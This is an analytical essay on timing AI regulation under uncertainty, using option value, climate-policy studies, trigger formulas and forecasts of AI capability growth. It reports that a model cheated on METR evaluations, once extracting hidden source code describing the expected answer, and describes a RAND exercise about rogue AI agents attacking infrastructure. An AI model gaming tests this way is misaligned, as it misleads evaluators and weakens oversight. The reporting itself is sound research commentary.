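Adopting the rule now is worth 10 on average, so a government that saw the choice as now or never would adopt it. But waiting is worth 40, because the government then adopts the rule only if growth is fast. The environmental and business versions of option value differ here, although Fisher treats them as equivalent. The environmental version, quasi-option value, is 50 − 10 = 40, which is what the information is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. The business version, Dixit and Pindyck's measure, is 40 − 10 = 30, because it also subtracts the loss from waiting.

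The table leaves out the chance of a serious harm during the year. Suppose the rule would prevent a harm equivalent to a loss of 120, which has probability r of occurring before the government decides. Waiting is then worth 40 − 120r, which is more than 10 only if r is below 25 per cent. If the harm is possible only when growth is fast, its probability in that future must reach 50 per cent to justify acting at once.

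People who disagree about growth can use the same calculation to find out whether their disagreement affects the decision. If r, the chance of harm during the wait, is zero, anyone who puts the chance of fast growth between 10 and 87.5 per cent should prefer to wait. The upper limit falls to 72.5 per cent if r is 10 per cent, and to 50 per cent if r is 25 per cent. Two officials could therefore agree to wait even if one thinks fast growth unlikely and the other thinks it probable, as long as both consider the coming year fairly safe.

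The result also depends on how irreversible the rule is. Suppose the rule expires after a year unless the legislature renews it, and this reduces the loss under slow growth from 80 to 20. Adopting it now is then worth 40, the same as waiting, and any chance of harm while waiting makes acting now the better choice. This works only if the rule really would expire. Agencies and companies adapt to a rule, and some of them will lobby to keep it.

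### Early and late action on the climate

In Arrow and Fisher's example, only building is irreversible. In many policy disputes, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment may be impossible to recover, so a policy's costs can be as permanent as the harm it prevents. A power company that scraps a coal plant early can't get the plant back, but if it keeps the plant running, the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Economists have studied which kind of irreversibility matters more for the timing of climate policy.

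*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared two climate policies for 1992 to 2002. The moderate policy relied on energy conservation alone, while the aggressive policy added a switch to other fuels. After 2002, governments would follow the cheapest path that kept warming below a target. Which policy was cheaper depended on that target and on *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

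| Climate sensitivity (°C) | Moderate start is cheaper if the warming target is above (°C) |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |

Governments that were content with 3 degrees of warming could therefore start slowly whatever the sensitivity. For those that wanted to stay below 2 degrees, the aggressive start was cheaper at a sensitivity of 2.5 or more. A follow-up, *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices* (Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, 1994), added sudden changes such as a shift in ocean circulation. These raised the long-term cost but had little effect on the cost difference between the two starts, which was already fairly small. Cheaper technology saved much more, whichever start governments chose.

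Energy modellers Alan Manne and Richard Richels described early emissions cuts as insurance in their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. In their analysis, governments choose how far to cut before they know how serious the problem is, then adjust once they learn more. The best early cut depends on how quick and accurate the research is, so good research can partly replace early cuts. Gary Yohe used a similar design in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences* (1996). He found that even a very small chance of high climate sensitivity combined with high damage justified a modest rise in the carbon tax, though the rise was disproportionately large relative to that chance.

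In 2004 Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger studied governments that did not yet know what their target should be. *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (Yohe 2007) describes the design. The team assigned probabilities to nine values of climate sensitivity, from 30 per cent for 1.5 degrees to 7 per cent for 9 degrees. A worldwide carbon tax would begin in 2005. In 2035 governments would learn the true sensitivity and the right target, and reset the tax.

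According to the University of Illinois, the cheapest plan was a tax that started at $10 per ton of carbon, or about five cents on a gallon of gasoline, and rose to $33 over the 30 years to 2035. A lower tax would leave governments too much to do after 2035, and a higher one would make them spend too much before then. Doing nothing for 30 years made some temperature targets impossible to reach, even though the purpose of waiting was to keep options open.

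Yohe's later calculations suggest that the freedom to adjust matters as well as the early start. For a warming limit of 3 degrees, holding greenhouse gases at a fixed concentration of 550 parts per million cost an average of $1.8 trillion and still had more than a one in three chance of exceeding the limit. If governments started early and adjusted in 2035 to what they had learned, they stayed within the limit at all nine sensitivities, at an average cost of $535 billion. If the limit proved unnecessary in 2035, the early start still had an average benefit of $106 billion. Yohe acknowledges that these figures depend on the model. He also gave future generations' welfare the same weight as that of people alive today, which tends to favour early action.

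The 2035 date is optimistic. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites one estimate that scientists might need at least 50 years to determine climate sensitivity. It also cites a 2003 study by Ambrosi and colleagues, which found that precautionary policy could cause large economic regrets if sensitivity turned out to be low, so finding out before 2030 would be valuable. Nobody can count on an early answer, however valuable, and the same is true of the AI rule. Even if there is no risk of harm, waiting a year with only a one in four chance of settling the question is worth 10, no more than adopting the rule immediately.

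Governments can also act partway. In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied a policymaker who knows the result she wants but not how strongly her policy will affect it. If the effect has a mean of μ and a variance of σ², she should divide the dose she would choose under certainty by 1 + σ²/μ². When the standard deviation is as large as the mean, she should use half that dose. Central bankers often cite this result as a reason for caution. Yohe adds that it can mislead them if losses grow quickly beyond some threshold. In 2003 the US Federal Reserve acted against deflation for this reason, although most standard forecasts did not predict any.

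### Planning a series of decisions

The climate studies allowed governments one chance to change course. In *Sequential climate change policy*, Parson and Karwat expect that managing climate change will take a sequence of decisions. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat published *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, a method for planning such a sequence. They developed it for Dutch water management, where the national Delta Programme plans for floods and droughts many decades ahead.

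Planners first look for each policy's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets its goal. If the coastal town can afford $50 million, its low dike reaches its tipping point when the sea has risen 75 centimetres. The planners work out when that would happen in each future, so they don't need to predict a single date. The low dike will last 50 years if the sea rises 1.5 centimetres a year, and 150 years if the sea rises half a centimetre a year.

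They then work out which policies could take over at each tipping point, and draw the results like an underground railway map. Each line is a policy, and the stations are the points where people can switch to another. The map also shows when a choice closes off a route. If the town lets people build houses right behind the low dike, for example, it may have no room for the wider base of a high one. A planner can use the map to find cheap first steps that keep several good routes open.

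Finally, the planners choose signposts and triggers. A *signpost* is an indicator they monitor, such as the average height of the sea, and a *trigger* is the level of that indicator at which they take a prepared action. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because the action takes time. If the high dike takes 15 years to build and the sea is rising 1.5 centimetres a year, the town has to start building when the rise reaches 52.5 centimetres, because the sea will rise another 22.5 centimetres during construction.

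London's flood defences are a well-known example of this approach. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, covers several routes, such as improving the existing Thames Barrier or building a new one further down the river. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often it has to close the barrier. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now expects to choose a route for the end of the century by 2040, so that the new defences can be in place by 2070. The city can allow 30 years for construction only because the sea rises slowly.

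### Where to put a trigger

A slow, steady rise is fairly easy to plan for. An indicator that keeps doubling leaves much less room for error. Suppose AI capability doubles every d months and is now at level x. After t months it will be x × 2^(t/d). If the response takes L months and has to be in place before capability reaches a dangerous level D, the highest safe trigger is

D / 2^(L/d).

Estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete include about four months and about seven months. With a lead time of 12 months, the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level if the doubling time is four months, and at about 30% of it if the doubling time is seven. If officials think danger begins at tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month's work, they have to start responding when systems can do 20-hour tasks in the faster case,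 or 49-hour tasks in the slower one.

If officials plan for a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, systems will go from 49 hours to 160 in just under seven months, and the response will arrive about five months late. In the opposite case, the response will be ready nine months early. Acting early means nine months of a measure that nobody needed yet, while acting late might allow the harm the measure was meant to prevent. Officials who can't agree on the growth rate therefore have reason to plan for the fastest one they find credible, unless the measure itself does a lot of damage.

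Lead time runs from when the indicator reaches its trigger to when the response takes effect. In that time, officials have to notice the change, agree on what it means, get legal authority and carry out the response. If they measure capability only every three months, the worst-case lead time rises from 12 months to 15. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger has to be 13.5 times lower than the dangerous level instead of 8. If preparation cuts the lead time to six months, the factor falls to 2.8, and officials can wait until systems complete tasks of about 57 hours. A shorter lead time lets them act on better evidence and makes unnecessary action less likely.

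The formula assumes that one number measures the danger and grows at a steady rate. But Kolt and colleagues warned that a specific dangerous AI ability could appear suddenly, without first passing through a level that gave warning. The formula also assumes that officials know D, but they may disagree about D as much as they do about growth.

### False alarms, gaming and inaction

The lower a trigger is set, the more false alarms it will produce. In the winter of 2013–14, the Environment Agency closed the Thames Barrier 50 times, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. Over the next few years, the annual number fell back to single figures. If the agency had started building a new barrier because of that winter, it would have spent billions of pounds in response to unusual weather.

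False alarms can be common even if an indicator is fairly accurate. Suppose a real danger is approaching in 5 per cent of years, and the indicator goes off in 90 per cent of those years but also in 10 per cent of safe ones. Only about a third of alarms will then be real. If officials wait until a second, independent indicator with the same accuracy also goes off, 81 per cent of the alarms they act on will be real, but they will miss 19 per cent of real dangers instead of 10 per cent. It may be better to prepare after one alarm, with cheap steps such as calling in inspectors, and take the costly step only after the second. Acting in two stages adds to the lead time, so the first trigger has to be lower.

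People also change their behaviour once an indicator has consequences. If a rule applies above a certain amount of compute, a developer can stop just below it or divide the work into smaller parts. An indicator can also become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They suggest letting an agency update such definitions, since it can act faster than a legislature. But if an agency can change a trigger easily, the companies it regulates can pressure it to do so.

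Even a clear and accurate trigger has no effect if nobody acts on it. The European Union limits its members' budget deficits to 3 per cent of national output. France and Germany both exceeded this limit, and in November 2003 the other finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties. Nobody doubted the numbers, but the ministers did not want to punish two powerful governments. A legislature can make such inaction less likely by having the response begin automatically unless legislators vote to stop it, but a false alarm would then also start the response automatically.

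### The dispute over waiting to regulate AI

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against rushing to pass AI bills. Rinehart responds to the common worry that law is falling behind technology by arguing that regulators hold an option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The value of a new rule should therefore account for the flexibility the regulator gives up by adopting it.

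He also argues that while the government waits, it can still rely on consumer protection law, product recalls, court cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. In the terms of the worked example, he is claiming that r is small. He admits that waiting leaves companies without clear rules, but thinks badly designed state laws would be worse.

The option argument is sound but incomplete. The worked example supports waiting if the coming year is safe and informative, but Rinehart does not estimate the chance of serious harm during the wait or how long a government would need to respond. A firm with an option to build a factory knows roughly how long construction will take. If a regulator has no staff who can judge an AI system, its option is worth much less because it may be unable to use its authority in time. Rinehart writes that for existential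 risks "detection is more important than prevention", but someone has to build the means of detection.

Winter and Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but they disagree with Rinehart about what to do in the meantime. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They recommend requiring AI developers to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, funding government testing, strengthening security at AI companies and recruiting more technical staff than current rules require. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and political effort on this. Lempert and Hammitt gave similar advice about the climate in *Global warming, let's take this decade to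 prepare* (1993), putting research, new technology and institutional reform ahead of fixed emissions targets.

The trigger formula shows why the order matters. Suppose a government needs three years to build the capacity to respond and another year to use it. If it starts building only when a trigger goes off, its lead time is 48 months. The trigger would then have to be about 116 times lower than the dangerous level if the doubling time is seven months, and 4,096 times lower if it is four months. If danger begins at 160-hour tasks, those triggers are tasks of about 80 minutes and 2 minutes, which leading AI systems passed long ago. If the government builds the capacity beforehand, its lead time is 12 months and the factors fall to 3.3 and 8.

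This capacity is insurance, and Winter and Bullock think taxpayers would pay most of the premium. They describe the burden on companies as negligible, and say that one earlier federal proposal would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They concede that independent audits would cost companies more. Their case for almost unlimited spending is weaker. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, the remaining chance of doing some good would justify its cost many times over. That depends on how much good it would do, and money spent on one precaution can't be spent on another.

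A government with more power to regulate might use it too soon. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also worry that officials could use emergency powers to punish political opponents or entrench themselves, so their plan does not expand those powers. This precaution is reasonable, but it slows the response. They report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so even a well-informed agency that told Congress exactly what to do could wait a long time for permission to act.

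### If-then commitments

Winter and Bullock also suggest *if-then commitments*, which are rules that take effect only if a specified condition occurs. Supporters and opponents of strict rules may both accept such a commitment, because each side expects to be proved right. A sceptic who thinks dangerous systems are decades away gives up very little by agreeing to strict rules that would apply only if such systems appeared.

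AI companies were the first to try this on a large scale, through voluntary policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its systems could do. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes sense for a single firm, since its rivals would continue development while it paused, but it means that competition can prevent a pause when many companies are close to the trigger.

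OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, another voluntary policy, sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have them during development. The second rule matters because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone outside has used it. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judges when a model has crossed them, and chooses the response, so a government that relied on such a commitment would have no control over any of the three.

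### What officials wanted to have ready

RAND ran a role-play exercise called "Robot Insurgency" to study what a government would need in an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

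The participants' main difficulty was choosing a response before they knew who the attacker was. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but to get China's help shutting down networks if it was a rogue AI. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice and to shut down selected machines rather than everything. They asked for backups for essential services, a prepared channel to Beijing and plans for working with other countries, and in some sessions for secure communications and plans for what to tell the public. Many participants thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a summary of its wider work on advanced AI, likewise concludes that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before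 it happens.

The exercise is weak evidence for any particular measure. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and 11 of those 17 were in a single session. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. RAND invited many people because they already worked on AI or were interested in it. The organisers also wrote a story in which existing defences fail, so participants' requests for better ones are unsurprising. Participants did not have to pay for the measures on their list or choose between them. The exercise also could not show how likely such an attack is.

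The sessions are more useful for showing how one decision depends on another. Participants found that they couldn't choose a response to an attack without tracing it, which an official might previously have considered a job for investigators afterwards. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. If groups with a tracing tool make faster or better decisions than groups without one, that would be a stronger reason to pay for it.

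## How fast AI capability may grow, and how far estimates differ

The trigger calculations used doubling times of four months and seven months, and officials who planned for the wrong one were either five months late or nine months early. If people disagreed about the growth rate only because they lacked data, better measurements would settle the matter. Lempert and colleagues call the uncertainty deep if people also can't agree on what drives the growth or on the odds of different outcomes. AI has both kinds of uncertainty. Analysts can predict test scores a few months ahead fairly well, but they disagree about what the scores mean for real work and whether the growth rate will change.

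### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has AI systems attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each system's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the system works, since AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

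*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The writer Dror Poleg lists METR's later estimates of the doubling time as 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, estimated 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

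The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That growth requires log₂(167/16), or 3.38, doublings. These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast by METR.

| Models included | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original study | about 207 days | 700 days |
| Since 2019, later estimate | 188 days | 640 days |
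| Since 2023 | 129 days | 440 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 days |

The starting figure is uncertain. METR has warned since May 2026, on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true starting point were 8 hours, reaching 167 hours would take one more doubling, which would add 89 days at the fastest rate and 207 at the slowest. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure.

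Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

In November, METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR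 asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

### Predicting the next few months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models of the earlier type.

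As a rule of thumb, a 5-point rise in the index corresponds to a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. A rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, and 6 points a year implies ten months. The 4.3-month figure is close to METR's recent estimates, but they only partly confirm it because both measures rely mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

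Epoch AI expects a new leading model on 1 January 2027 to score between 166 and 176, with 90 per cent confidence. That range spans about nine months of progress at the current rate, which a planner could treat as ordinary uncertainty. But Epoch AI assumes that the trend since 2024 will continue. Someone extending the older trend to June 2026 would have predicted a score of about 144, but the best model that month scored 162.

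### Test scores and real work

Models may do much worse in real jobs than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own researchers use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

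If real work stayed 33 times behind the tests, it would be five doublings behind, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months, so a gap of this size does not by itself mean that progress is slow. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected.

Other figures from OpenAI suggest faster progress. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's AI agents completed 23 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 per cent by the autumn. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By the autumn the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at these lower success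 rates more than doubled in well under a year. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Results varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs them.

The growth rate that matters therefore depends on how reliable AI has to be. A company that wants to replace a researcher needs a high success rate, but a hacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success. For some dangers, then, the faster growth estimates are more relevant.

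### How long a compute limit keeps its meaning

A government that regulates AI through compute also needs to know how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. *Frontier progress* is improvement in the best that any AI system can do. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier system could already do. Someone who doubts that frontier progress will be fast can still expect fast catch-up progress, which gradually makes a compute limit less effective at covering a particular capability.

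If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs compute C today will need C/gᵗ after t years. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log g years.

| g, the yearly fall | Years for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1/9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1/36 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1/256 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1/3,600 |

The first value comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their margin of error, from five to 14 months, corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3, so 6 is slightly above their range. The two highest values come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which he presented as a quick analysis. He compared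 the abilities of models released from 2023 to 2025, and included gains from the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Predicting text is easy to define but only loosely related to what people worry about. Tests of ability are more relevant, but a developer can raise a small model's score by training it on the answers of a larger one, whose compute does not count towards the small model's total. In one example from Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 129 in July 2024, and less than eight months later Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with one-fifteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so this comparison does not give a value for g.

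If a legislature reviews its limit every two years, developers could reach the capability with a ninth of the original compute by the first review, even at the lowest estimated rate. At the highest rate, the rule would stop covering the capability within months.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The growth rate could also change because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Suppose the horizon doubles in four months now, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Going from 16 hours to 167 would take about 12 months, compared with 13.5 if the doubling time stayed at four months, and current measurements could easily miss that difference. But ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take 26 months instead of 40. Two experts could therefore fit the same data about equally well and expect very different futures.

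METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 looking for this effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 and estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

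Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

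Naam argues that some of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its rivals. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in September 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic had gained 15.5 points and had the highest score of any company. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but it makes the 80 per cent figure less certain. OpenAI's own tracking shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the industry.

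Researchers also disagree about the next few years. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Most specialists at OpenAI told the company that people still supplied the main ideas behind its latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord expects some slowdown. He points out on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*) that the training method behind recent gains works only where a computer can check the answer. He also thinks developers can expand it only so far before it uses as much compute as the rest of training.

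People also disagree about whether progress has already passed a dangerous point. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans stricter security once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August the company did not believe it had reached that point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought after METR's visit that Anthropic probably had.

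### Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by nearly two decades, partly because forecasters define such AI differently. The examples below come from *Broad Timelines*, an essay Ord published with Forethought in March 2026, and from one critic's reply.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026–27 |
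| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, a few years ago | AI able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
| A critic of Ord's essay | Full automation of AI research and development | By early 2031 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong | 2038 |
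| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Erdil's standard is demanding because a few kinds of remote work that are hard to automate could delay full automation until years after AI had transformed most of the others. AI might meet Ord's standard before then, so someone who expects AI to meet Ord's standard in 2038 and someone who expects it to meet Erdil's in 2045 might disagree less than their dates suggest.

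Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, included a curve on which AI could do four-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of that year. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was a few months too early on METR's tests. However, Naam finds that the scenario overestimated performance on real work more than a hundredfold.

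Other forecasters were too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimates a speedup of about 2 times for progress at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Erdil have moved closer together since 2023, Kokotajlo to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. This is some sign that evidence changes forecasters' minds, but their central estimates are still 15 years apart.

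### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should have "broad timelines", meaning a probability distribution spread over many years, instead of asking which side is right. When well-informed people disagree for years, he argues, anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates is assuming that many equally capable people are wrong. Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but his 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to after 2050, and he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2028, his most likely year. Ord's own range runs from three years to 100.

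A single forecast date does not show this spread. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next and 13 per cent in the one after. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Publicising a single year can also damage public trust, since people may dismiss all warnings about AI if that year passes without incident.

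Ord warns officials against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until it is too late for anything but crude measures.

He recommends hedging against early arrival because the world is least prepared for it. That means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

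Suppose 60 researchers can prepare for either early or late arrival, and each reduces the harm in the future they prepare for by 1 unit. Without preparation, early arrival would cause 100 units of harm and late arrival 60. If the researchers split evenly, the harms are 70 and 30. If 50 work on early arrival and 10 on late arrival, both harms are 50. Up to that point, moving researchers to early arrival is a hedge because it narrows the spread of outcomes. If all 60 work on early arrival, the harms are 40 and 60, and late arrival becomes the worse future. Moving the last ten is a bet because it widens the spread again.

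Some effort should go into preparing for transformative AI to arrive late, because long projects would then have time to pay off. Starting a research field or training students can achieve a lot over ten years but almost nothing in two. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20 per cent. The world may also be very different by 2035. For example, different companies could be in the lead, and American limits on chip exports could have pushed China to build a strong chip industry.

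### The reply that early arrival should still come first

Critics accept that the distribution of arrival dates is wide but think most people should still concentrate on the early ones. They argue that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more. They also consider early arrival more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. They add that preparations for early arrival would usually help if AI came later too, while long projects would be little use if it came in two years.

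The example of the 60 researchers shows that this can be consistent with hedging, since up to five-sixths of them could work on early arrival without turning the hedge into a bet. The critics' last point is harder to accept as a general rule. Training inspectors would help whenever AI arrived, but Ord's point about chip exports suggests that a restriction designed for the next three years could make things worse in ten years.

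Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes how likely each AI arrival date is from how much good people could do if that date were correct. It accepts that neglect and danger are reasons to favour early dates, but argues that people who favour them overlook important considerations on the other side. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving. On Kokotajlo's distribution, that is soon after 2028 instead of 2030. Delaney would also have staff at AI companies concentrate on very early dates and people still at school on later ones.

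### Whether an agreed distribution would be enough

If everyone adopted the same broad distribution, analysts could in principle return to expected value and weight each policy's results by the agreed probabilities. However, it is difficult to agree on a distribution. Ord suggests that combining several experts' forecasts is a reasonable option, but people would have to decide how much weight to give each expert.

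The rule in the earlier example was worth 100 if AI grew fast and −80 if it grew slowly, so it is better than no rule if the chance of fast growth is above 44 per cent. If "fast" means that transformative AI arrives within about five years, the chance is near 50 per cent in Kokotajlo's forecast and near 20 per cent in Ord's, ignoring the difference in their definitions. Averaging the two forecasts then makes the rule worthwhile only if Kokotajlo's gets more than about 80 per cent of the weight. Supporters and opponents of the rule would have good reason to argue about that weight, as they did about the date.

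Agreeing on a probability distribution for arrival dates would settle only one of the three disagreements in Lempert and colleagues' definition. Calculating expected value also requires an estimate of what each policy would achieve in each future. For a compute limit, this depends on g, for which estimates run from 3 to 60. People would still disagree about how to compare a catastrophe with years of delayed medical research.

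Some decisions require even less agreement. In the same example, waiting a year was the best choice for anyone who thought the year would be safe and put the chance of fast growth between 10 and 87.5 per cent. That range includes both Kokotajlo's 50 per cent and Ord's 20. But the example assumed that a year would be long enough to learn how fast AI was growing. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until transformative AI is almost here, a government that waits will mostly lose time.

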